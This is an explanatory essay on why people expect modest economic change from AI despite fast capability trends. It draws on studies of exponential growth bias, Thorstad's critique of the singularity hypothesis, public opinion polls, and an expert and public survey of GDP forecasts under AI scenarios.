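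People give different forecasts when asked about total growth than when asked about yearly rates. In an online experiment that the Berlin School of Economics summarises, Haan, Sun, Weinhardt and Weizsäcker asked more than 3,000 people in the United States about the stock market over the next ten years. Forecasts of the total change were more pessimistic than forecasts of average annual growth. The forecasts of the total were also about twice as strongly associated with how people invested in a fictional ten-year decision. The experiment did not test forecasts of economic growth, but if the same is true there, a person could forecast a high annual rate for the age of AI and still plan for a much smaller change.

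## Why people reject forecasts whose arithmetic they accept

Some people won't believe where a growth rate leads, even when you show them exactly. *Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) reports two experiments on this disbelief. Several hundred people in the United States took part, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. Participants underestimated what AI could do, which the researchers attribute to exponential growth bias. They also rejected unwelcome consequences of rapid progress, even when they had predicted the rate of progress themselves.

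Meikle attributes the rejection to motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true. This tendency is strongest when the facts are ambiguous. Someone with a 40% lifetime risk of cancer might estimate it at 20% because they feel healthy and don't want to fall ill. Most people don't want to live in a world where AI is smarter than they are, so they may conclude that AI won't get that smart.

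### Unwelcome conclusions

Meikle's doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), which Bonner supervised, had already reported six studies of the same ideas. In one, 802 Americans said whether humans or computers were more intelligent, and chose a factor of a hundred, a thousand or a million for the difference. They also chose whether computers' intelligence was growing by 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250% a year. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied for fifty years later, and they rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7. For example, someone who answered that humans were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year read that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Half of the study compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans, on the assumption that people would mind less if computers surpassed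 chimpanzees.

Exponential growth bias can't explain disagreement here, because participants saw the result already worked out. The table gives the average ratings from this study and from two others that compared bad news with good news.

| What participants rated | Less welcome version | More welcome version | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers compared with humans, or with chimpanzees, in 50 years | 4.29 | 4.54 | 0.16 |
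| The same, among people who chose growth of 50% or more | 4.31 | 4.89 | 0.36 |
| Advances by 2040, 2060 or 2080, with bad or good effects | 3.66 | 4.15 | 0.38 |
| Computers replace people in nearly all jobs, or help them | 3.48 | 4.09 | 0.34 |

The gaps are all in the direction Meikle predicted, but they are small, and "reject" is a strong word for some of these ratings. At 50% growth or more, even the most cautious starting point implies that computers will be over 600 times more intelligent than humans in fifty years. People who read such results rated them 4.31 on average, slightly on the side of agreement.

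The comparison with chimpanzees also has a simpler explanation. It is easier to believe that computers will far outdo a chimpanzee than that they will far outdo a person, whether or not you mind either outcome. Participants also had to choose from fixed growth rates, so their answers were not quite their own predictions. Someone who would have said 10% had to choose between 1% and 25%, and over fifty years, growth of 10% a year multiplies a quantity by about 117, whereas 25% multiplies it by about 70,000. The questions also assumed that all minds fit on one scale, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* disputes, and Meikle concedes that participants may not have shared that assumption. Finally, a person who picks 50% and then balks at "600,000 times" may have realised that the rate can't last for fifty years. That would be a sensible correction, but we can't tell from the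 rating whether it was that or wishful thinking.

The study of good and bad effects, which avoids the problem of chimpanzees, told some participants that by 2060 computers or robots would be able to do most human tasks, "thus creating mass unemployment". Others read that this would free people to pursue their passions, and a control group read only the prediction about tasks. The unemployment version creates a different problem, because someone could accept the prediction about tasks but give a low rating based on their views about economics, doubting that unemployment would follow. Participants did not find the positive version more believable than the neutral one (4.15 against 4.16).

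These results suggest that people agree somewhat less with a forecast when it comes with bad news, but they don't show that bad news is the main reason for doubt. The participants were Americans on an online work platform who earned between 10 and 30 cents per study, and none of the questions was about economic growth. Someone who hopes to become rich may also have a motive to believe in a growth explosion.

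The evidence that people underestimate AI itself is mixed. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would manage various tasks, including four that they had already managed, such as beating a professional poker player. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030. But the participants may not have heard about these achievements, so growth bias isn't needed to explain their answers. Another group estimated when AI would be able to do most human jobs. Their median dates were 2040 for a 50% chance and 2055 for a 90% chance. AI experts had given 2045 and 2075 a few years before. These results did not support Meikle's prediction that laypeople would expect slower progress than experts.

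### Habit, strangeness and distrust

People who have known only slow growth may find fast growth hard to believe, even when it brings nothing bad. The study of jobs in the table's last row tested something close to this. Its 909 participants read that computers would affect 50,000 American jobs in 2018, and that this number would rise each year by 50,000, by 10% or by 50%. They then rated the claim that computers would replace or help people in essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the rate. Average agreement was 3.99 for the steady addition, 3.76 for 10% and 3.63 for 50%. Only the difference between the steady addition and 50% was statistically significant, and it was small. The 2055 date was cautious, since 50,000 jobs growing at 50% a year would pass the total of 125 million in 2038. Meikle had expected people to resist fast growth more strongly when the outcome was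 bad, but found no clear sign of that.

For most of history, people who expected the future to resemble the past were right. Meikle imagines a woman from the 1700s who travels 3,000 years into the past and finds people walking nearly everywhere and heating their homes with fire, as they do in her own time. If she went 300 years forward instead, she would find jet aircraft and the internet. Today's rich countries have had about 150 years of fairly steady growth, which is evidence about next year's growth but much weaker evidence about growth in an economy where machines can replace workers.

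People may also dismiss some forecasts simply because they sound like science fiction. The best evidence in Meikle's data is that some participants said computers would never do things they had already done. About 15% said computers would never correctly identify types of cancer in patients, and 10% said computers would never beat a human at matching images. The participants weren't asked why, so the link to science fiction is a guess.

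Distrust of the forecaster is an easier reason to defend. The executives who make the boldest predictions about AI often run companies that sell it, and their predictions are weak evidence if they would predict enormous change whatever the facts. Meikle notes that experts who sound independent may also be too hopeful, because many of them work on the problems they predict will be solved. At a conference, Meikle asked Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who claimed to be more pessimistic than most experts, said probably not until 2025 or 2030. The median answer of 100 laypeople was 2055. 2025 has passed and people still drive nearly all of those miles, so the laypeople's caution looks better now than it did then.

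Listeners who distrust a speaker with a financial stake in AI have less reason to believe the speaker's forecast, but their distrust is not a reason to expect ordinary growth. They can check the growth model's assumptions themselves.

### Following the curve

In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared commentary on AI with the early weeks of Covid-19, when many people ignored a clear exponential trend. There is good evidence that people misread the epidemic. In a study from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two. Overall, participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Even some heads of state failed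 to respond or played down the danger, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*.

The Covid comparison combines several failures, though. The participants who guessed case numbers didn't understand the curve. *Can We Do Better Next Time?*, a study of Italians' response to the epidemic, suggests that attachment to the status quo may have kept people shaking hands and holding big parties, which people can do even when they know the figures. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether visible trends would prompt action on AI. Christiano expected strange events to alarm nearly everyone before extremely powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied that Covid had spread in fairly predictable waves, yet governments had not rushed to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses.

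In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), the economist Samuel Hammond calls the repeated underestimation of AI progress "exponential blindness". Hammond thinks most people already accept that AI is important, and now disagree about how large its effects will be and when they will come. His example is the length of task that AI can complete reliably, measured by the time a person would need. In tests by the organisation METR, that length has been doubling every five to seven months. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that this trend was about to flatten. On the day their paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the trend, and Hammond thinks this effectively refuted the paper's argument.

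The new models did refute the claim that progress was about to stall, but they couldn't show that it never will. A common model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, on which a quantity of size y grows at the rate

r(1 − y/K)

where K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the very start. When y is 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as at the start, and at 10% it is 90% as fast. Early measurements therefore look almost the same with a ceiling as without one. If the quantity at first doubles every six months, it needs only about 19 months to get from 10% of the ceiling to 50%, where growth is half as fast. Someone who waits for the bend to appear in the data will get little warning of it.

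History gives people reasons both to trust and to doubt forecasts of accelerating growth. In 1990, scientists planned to decode the human genome in 15 years, although they had decoded only one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. They expected computing to speed up exponentially, and they finished in 13 years. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Instead, growth has slowed, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

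In one of Meikle's examples, a disease starts with one person and the number of infected people doubles every day. Less than 1% of the world has it after 27 days, and everyone has it a week later. The trend then has to stop, because nobody is left to infect. Extrapolation is a good guide for as long as whatever drives the growth lasts, so it is useful to ask what drives it and when that might run out.

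A trend in what AI can do is also different from a trend in output. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI can handle grows between 11-fold and 28-fold in two years, while an economy growing by 2.5% a year gets about 5% larger. When METR let experienced open-source programmers use AI, the tools slowed them down, though people had expected the opposite, according to notes on a 2025 conference talk from AI Engineer. Those tools are now badly out of date, but it is still true, as the notes point out, that tests of AI working alone don't measure how productive people are with it. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the related complaint that readers treat METR's graph as a measure of AI's general ability, which is more than METR's staff say it shows.

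People who take rapid growth seriously can still disagree widely about its timing. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, one researcher's median estimate for when growth would pass 5% was about 35 years away, and another's was 10 to 15 years. The researcher with the earlier estimate thought the timing of 30% growth was so uncertain that giving a median date might be misleading.

### Thorstad's objection

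Some sceptics reject the idea of endless acceleration because they have examined the case for it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that its growth would then keep accelerating.

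Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He means that the claim has a low initial probability, which strong evidence could raise, not that a forecast should be dismissed because it sounds like science fiction. He then gives four reasons to expect a slowdown. First, good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Second, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of the steps in a program become instantaneous, the program runs only ten times faster. Third, chips run into physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms. Fourth, intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people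 would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

To support the last of these reasons, Thorstad cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. Whether those gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also invites defenders of the hypothesis to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's task length is now a candidate, if one accepts it as a measure of intelligence.

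Thorstad's reply to Nick Bostrom disputes the assumption that an AI becomes easier to improve as its intelligence grows. In Bostrom's model, the speed at which an AI's intelligence, I, increases equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to I and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also falls as 1/I, the speed is proportional to I², and intelligence approaches infinity within a finite time, which is 18 months in Bostrom's example. Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by pointing to the regular doubling of computer hardware, which he treated as the product of roughly constant effort. In fact, difficulty was rising. Each doubling took more research than the one before, and between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen.

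This is a strong reply to Bostrom's argument, but it doesn't rule out a growth explosion. Thorstad sets aside "weaker economic claims", which he considers highly contentious but worth serious attention. A growth explosion would not need to be as fast as an intelligence explosion. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is slower than most defenders of an intelligence explosion have in mind. An economy growing by 30% a year would take 26 years to grow that much.

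Several of his reasons for expecting a slowdown also apply to economies, and the growth models already account for some of them, such as ideas becoming harder to find. But a limit that rules out a thousandfold rise in intelligence may still allow a growth explosion, since even a one-off rise in output counts as explosive if it happens quickly enough.

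## How large a change the public expects from AI

Most people have never come across growth models or the arguments against them, but pollsters have asked many thousands of people what they expect AI to do. They have rarely asked how large the change will be. When they have, they have usually asked people to compare AI with an older technology, and the answers depend heavily on which technology it is.

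### AI compared with other technologies

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked 2,301 US adults to rank AI against other technologies. The median respondent put it level with the smartphone, below electricity and the steam engine. Only 7% put it above every other technology.

Gallup's respondents seemed to expect more. In *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?*, 56% of US adults said AI would have a bigger impact on society than the internet. The share was 57% for the computer, 59% for the smartphone, 66% for robotics and 52% for the telephone when it was new. Gallup ran the survey on 2–15 June 2025 (Newsmax, *Gallup Poll*, 2025).

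The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because someone who ranks AI above the internet but below electricity would count toward Gallup's 56% but not Searchlight's 7%. They do conflict over the smartphone. If Searchlight's median respondent ranks AI level with it, no more than half can rank AI higher, yet 59% of Gallup's respondents did. One possible reason is that people rank AI lower when they have to place it on the same scale as electricity and the steam engine, because they think about how much those inventions changed.

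AI can rank first when the alternatives are weaker. When Ipsos asked people to rank innovations by their impact on society, AI ranked first on a list that also included cybersecurity, electric vehicles, robots, alternative proteins and GLP-1 weight-loss drugs.

No technology in these comparisons caused a growth explosion, so someone who ranks AI with the smartphone probably expects ordinary growth, and someone who ranks it slightly above electricity might too. Anyone who expected a growth explosion would surely rank AI above everything else. The 7% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of Searchlight's respondents who expected one, and the true share is probably much smaller. Others may have understood how large such a change would be but thought it unlikely.

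*Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that 71% of voters in a July 2026 HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters believed AI was the start of a new industrial revolution. The phrase doesn't specify how large a change they expect, though it sounds much bigger than a new smartphone. The original Industrial Revolution took generations and raised growth to several times its earlier rate, but it led to nothing like a growth explosion. A person who expects a growth explosion and a person who expects a few decades of useful office software could both call AI an industrial revolution.

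In the same poll, 72% agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks. Almost exactly as many people accepted this very modest claim as accepted the grand one, so their agreement is a poor guide to how much change they expect.

People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which could have inflated the 71% if HarrisX asked voters to agree or disagree. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs a survey of Americans called AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) that gives an idea of how strong the tendency is. In 2023, the Sentience Institute found that 71% of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI down. When the question was about opposing such regulation, 37% opposed it. Together that makes 108%. Suppose that everyone has a view, that s is the percentage who really support regulation, and that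 each wording attracts an extra x points of agreement. Then

s + x = 71

(100 − s) + x = 37

which gives x = 4 and s = 67. If the effect on the HarrisX question was that small, about two thirds of voters would still see a new industrial revolution. The vagueness of the phrase probably matters more. Still, the tendency to agree may be stronger on a question that people have never thought about, and x would be larger than 4 if some respondents had no real view.

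Gallup asked people to choose between two statements about AI. One said it was "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives. The other said it was very different from what came before and "threatens to harm humans and society". Each statement got 49%. Someone who thought AI would be both unlike anything before it and wonderful had no suitable answer. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% chose the first statement, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Daily users may find AI less extraordinary than other people do, or only less threatening.

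### When people expect the most capable AI

Surveys about timing disagree even more. In the AIMS survey of 1,099 American adults in June and July 2023, the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence within five (*Public opinion on AI safety*). In a survey of 1,026 Swedes from June to October 2024, respondents seemed to think that AGI was more than 20 years away, according to *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025).

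The Swedish summary is misleading, though. The researchers first asked whether AI would ever lead to various developments, and then asked those who said yes when. Their version of AGI was "computers/robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans". Most people said this would never happen, and only 5.4% chose "more than 20 years". Among those who expected it, the median answer was 11 to 15 years. The table groups the answers for five of the six developments.

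| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major improvement in the standard of living | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |
| AI does all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |

So the real disagreement is between "never" and "within five years". Much of it probably comes from the questions. AIMS respondents were asked "If you had to guess, how many years from now", which implies that the event will happen. They also received no definitions of AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Their answers put AGI three years before human-level AI, though many experts would treat the two as roughly the same. The two years they predicted for AGI ended in mid-2025, and whether the prediction came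 true depends on how AGI is defined.

The Swedish question was more definite but also very demanding. Respondents had reason to answer no if even one job, such as priest or nursery teacher, seemed to need a human. This kind of wording affects experts' answers too. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Fors Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have made Swedes more sceptical. It might also explain why slightly more Swedes expected an uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job.

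The short dates in AIMS look especially doubtful for sentient AI. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, write that the American public expects sentient AI, like AGI and superintelligence, within two to five years. Yet in their sample of 1,099 adults from late 2024, only 35% said that sentient AI was possible at all and 40% were not sure, so many of the dates probably came from people who doubted that it would ever happen. People give much longer timelines when asked for probabilities. In a survey cited in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 838 members of the public gave a median 30% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034, and 60% by 2100.

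The choice of participants also affects the results. Pauketat and her co-authors gave the AIMS questions to a second group of 1,510 Americans, recruited through Prolific, a website that many researchers use. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific group wanted to ban the development of sentient AI, compared with 66% of the more representative sample. Differences of this size are too small to explain why the answer is "never" in one survey and "in five years" in another.

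The Swedish survey is probably the better guide, because people could answer "never" and the event was described at least roughly. But only a quarter of the people invited took part, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2024. The survey is also a rare example from outside the United States, since researchers have seldom studied when people expect AI to change society.

It also includes one of the few questions that come close to asking about economic growth. Only 40% of Swedes thought that AI would ever bring a major improvement in the standard of living, and half of those expected it within ten years. Even among the respondents whom the researchers classed as optimists based on their answers, about 40% expected no such improvement. Most Swedes did not expect a growth explosion that would make people like them much richer. The 40% of Swedes who expected a major improvement may not have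 expected an explosion either, because a person who thought AI would shorten the economy's doubling time from 28 years to 20 could fairly give the same answer.

### Pace, jobs and worry

Most recent polls ask whether AI is good or bad, or whether it is moving too fast. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

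The 64% of Americans who say AI is moving too fast are comparing its speed with the speed they would like, so their answer doesn't show that they expect a growth explosion. Someone who expects AI to do little for growth might still find it too fast because they fear for their job or are tired of fake videos. Today's pace might also seem too slow to a person who expects explosive growth and looks forward to it.

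Differences between the parties support this reading. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. But Democrats don't seem to expect more economic growth from AI than Republicans do. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 13% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans thought AI would have a positive effect on the economy over the next ten years.

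Small differences in the question also affect the results. A Fox News poll in January found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and an Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The figure in the 2023 AIMS survey was only 49%, but 19% of respondents were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, about 60% said "too fast". The same calculation for AP-NORC gives 66%, which reduces the increase from AIMS to AP-NORC from 15 points to 6.

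In March 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked 1,397 adults whether AI development was moving faster than they had expected, not as fast, or about as fast. 51% said faster and 8% said not as fast (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These answers don't show how large a change people expect, because someone who had expected almost nothing would be surprised by a decent chatbot.

Polls about jobs also don't measure how large a change people expect. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% thought AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of 3,270 adults surveyed in May 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years. These totals combine people who expect AI to eliminate 1% of jobs with people who expect it to eliminate 90%.

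Workers' views of their own jobs may be a better guide to how large a change they expect. Among the 800 employed people in the Quinnipiac sample, 69% were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that AI might make their jobs obsolete. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports somewhat more worry, at 41% of workers, but its question also covered cuts to hours. The simplest models of explosive growth assume machines that can do whatever a worker does, which would leave few jobs safe. Most workers would probably be more worried if they thought such machines were near. Gallup's respondents also still rated AI worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical advice.

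This evidence is indirect. Some workers will retire soon, and the question about obsolete jobs had no time limit. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, observed that people more readily predict a tougher job market than imagine themselves losing out in it. If so, some workers who aren't worried about their own jobs may still expect AI to bring enormous changes for other people.

Many people take seriously the possibility of one enormous change from AI, human extinction. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, a third saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). But even a 1% chance of extinction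 is a good reason to be very concerned, and people who fear extinction, such as Yudkowsky, don't necessarily expect the economy to boom first.

The answer options strongly affect how positive people appear. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares surveys from five pollsters that choose people at random, and leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for. The surveys include one by the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, and the October poll by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026). The table shows a 2026 result from each pollster.

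| Pollster, month and sample | Choice | Positive | Negative | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June (3,488) | More excited or more concerned | 9% | 52% | 37% |
| Gallup, May (3,270) | More good or more harm | 9% | 39% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March (1,330) | Positive or negative for the country in the next 10 years | 17% | 42% | 32% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March (1,397) | More good or more harm in daily life | 34% | 55% | No such option |
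| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October (2,545) | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | No such option |

Negative views outnumber positive ones in every poll, which is Roser's main point. But the positive share ranges from 9% to 42% and is highest in the two polls without a middle option. The questions also differ in other ways, so the middle option may not account for the whole range.

The middle option, "equally positive and negative", is especially uninformative about how large a change people expect. A person who expects AI to make the world vastly richer and also to put most people out of work could reasonably choose it, and so could a person who expects a few small gains and a few small losses.

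The same problem affects Annenberg's question about the economy, the closest these American polls come to asking about growth. 5% of respondents thought AI's impact on the economy over the next ten years would be "very positive", and 16% said "very negative". Few Americans seem to expect a boom they would welcome. But someone who expected explosive growth with the profits going to a handful of companies might well have answered "very negative".

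When people describe the future in their own words, many of their worries are about everyday life. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, recurring themes include distrust of what people see online and the loss of human skills. In a poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29% named higher electricity bills as their greatest concern and 21% named job losses. A person can feel strongly about these things without expecting the economy to grow faster.

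Pollsters could ask directly how large a change people expect. Quinnipiac asked about AI's current effect on daily life, and found that 21% of Americans thought it was affecting theirs "a lot" and 17% thought it was not affecting theirs at all. If the question were about 2036, "a lot" could mean almost anything, so a useful question about growth needs numbers, such as the GDP forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected from the public.

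## What economists, forecasters and the public predict in numbers

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how fast they expected the US economy to grow, and how fast it would grow if AI surpassed people at most tasks. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. In both cases, the median member of every group predicted growth far below explosive rates.

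### Who took part and what they answered

The researchers looked for economists in publications on AI, growth and technology, among conference speakers and at leading economics departments. They looked for AI experts at think tanks, well-funded start-ups and the companies that build the most advanced models. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. Of those 147, 121 met the criteria for their group. The members of the public came from CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for survey participants.

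Experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work, and superforecasters earned $60 an hour. The survey took eight hours on average. Members of the public received a flat $30, later raised to $40, so they had less reason to spend that long. The best written explanations also won prizes, but there were none for accuracy, which nobody can check before 2030.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

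| | Slow scenario | Moderate scenario | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Nearly all jobs that take up to five days | Better than every human freelancer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Rapid improvements to solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
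| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Load one in any US home, as fast as a person | Do the same anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

An AI system counted only if it could do these things as reliably as a professional and cost no more than a professional's pay. Respondents gave the probability that an expert panel at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for AI at that time.

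Respondents then forecast the average yearly growth of US GDP, adjusted for inflation, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. They gave an unconditional forecast (their overall best guess) and a conditional forecast for each scenario. For the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, they also gave a low figure and a high figure, with a 10% chance that growth would be below the low figure and a 10% chance that it would be above the high one.

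### The growth forecasts

In the table, "2030" and "2050" stand for the five years before each date. The probabilities are averages, and the growth figures are medians.

| Group | Probability of rapid scenario | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid | 80% range for 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
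| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |

The unconditional forecasts for 2030 are almost the same as actual growth over the five years to 2025, which averaged 2.4%, and slightly higher than most official projections. From these forecasts alone, we could learn little about how large a change people think AI could bring, because a best guess can leave out a boom that seems unlikely.

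Respondents also forecast growth on the assumption that AI would write prize-winning novels, run companies as well as a highly competent chief executive and do years of research in weeks. Even then, the median economist predicted growth of 3.5%, one percentage point more than without that assumption. The AI experts predicted 5.3%. At that rate the economy would double about every 13 years, five times as long as it would take at 30% growth.

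Even in the rapid scenario, few respondents thought a growth explosion at all likely. The median AI expert gave a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would exceed 9.3%. About three quarters of the AI experts put this threshold at 16% or less, roughly half the explosive rate. But a quarter of the AI experts gave a best guess of 10% growth or more, and one economist thought growth could reach about 20% before natural resources and people's capacity to consume held it back.

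Group medians do not show that some respondents expected an outcome more extreme than either a boom or business as usual. Respondents were to enter −100% if human economic activity ended. One superforecaster who expected unprecedented growth after rapid progress also entered −100% as the low figure for 2050, because they saw a 40% chance that AGI would lead to human extinction.

Exponential growth bias can't be the whole explanation for these low forecasts. Respondents had to give a yearly rate, so they didn't need to work out how large the economy would be in 2050. The question included an example of how to turn growth over several years into an average rate. Anyone who ignored compounding in that conversion would have given too high a rate.

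The bias could still have had an indirect effect. The scenarios described AI in 2030 and left respondents to imagine how much further it would improve by 2050. People who underestimated that improvement would probably have underestimated growth too.

From their other answers, most of these economists seem to have imagined an economy that still needed most of its workers, unlike the economy in the simplest models of explosive growth. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with about 62% today, and expected unemployment to be 6%. Workers would still receive 45% of output, down from 55%.

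Respondents who predicted faster growth also expected fewer adults to be in the labour force. Economists who forecast growth of at least 5% for 2030 in the rapid scenario expected 47% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, while the other economists expected 58%. The gap was wider among superforecasters, at 30% and 59%, but only ten of them were in the high-growth group.

The public's forecasts look much like the experts', but some members of the public had trouble with the questions. The three scenarios were supposed to cover every possibility, so an unconditional forecast should lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts. For 2050, 115 of the 401 members of the public gave an unconditional forecast outside that range, and the researchers excluded their answers. Some experts made the same mistake, but the researchers invited them to correct it, so the final numbers don't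 show how much more often the public made it.

Members of the public who thought rapid AI progress more likely predicted lower economic growth. Those who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability predicted growth of 4.0% in that scenario for 2050, while the others predicted 5.0%. Their unconditional forecasts were also lower, at 2.5% compared with 3.2%.

### Weaknesses of the survey

The forecasts for 2030 are a poor test of what people expect from very capable AI, and the forecasts for 2050 are much more informative. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the first forecasting period ends at the beginning of that year, so respondents were predicting growth for a period before AI reaches that level.

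However, the survey skipped the years from 2030 to 2044, so a respondent could have expected AI to multiply output in those years and growth to slow again once businesses had finished adopting it. One economist described such a path in a comment that appears in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the superforecasters who took part. Most of the economists probably didn't have it in mind. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for the income of a typical household in 2050 was $100,000 in 2023 prices, only 24% more than in 2023. If they had also expected output to multiply, they would have been predicting that hardly any of the gain would reach ordinary families.

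The scenarios also specified what AI could do but not how much people would use it. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could hold adoption back, so a low growth forecast may reflect an expectation of slow adoption. This is a natural explanation for 2030 but a weaker one for 2050, because businesses would by then have had well over a decade to adopt the technology. Some respondents did expect adoption to be that slow. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the median superforecaster predicted that people would use generative AI in a third of their working hours, while the median economist predicted 62%.

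The survey's presentation may have encouraged cautious answers. Respondents saw a chart of past growth while they made their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues accept that it may have influenced them too much. The researchers also asked experts to check for typing errors if they forecast growth below −2% or above 30%. This included anyone who predicted a strong growth explosion, though experts could keep their answers. The checks and exclusions had little effect on the medians. Before them, the economists' forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario was also 3.5%, and the public's was 5.0% instead of 4.5%.

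The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and to North Americans. Without this adjustment, the economists' forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario would have been 4.0%. The researchers had also hoped for 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but got two. Weighting can't make up for so few participants, so the survey is a poor guide to what the most prominent economists think.

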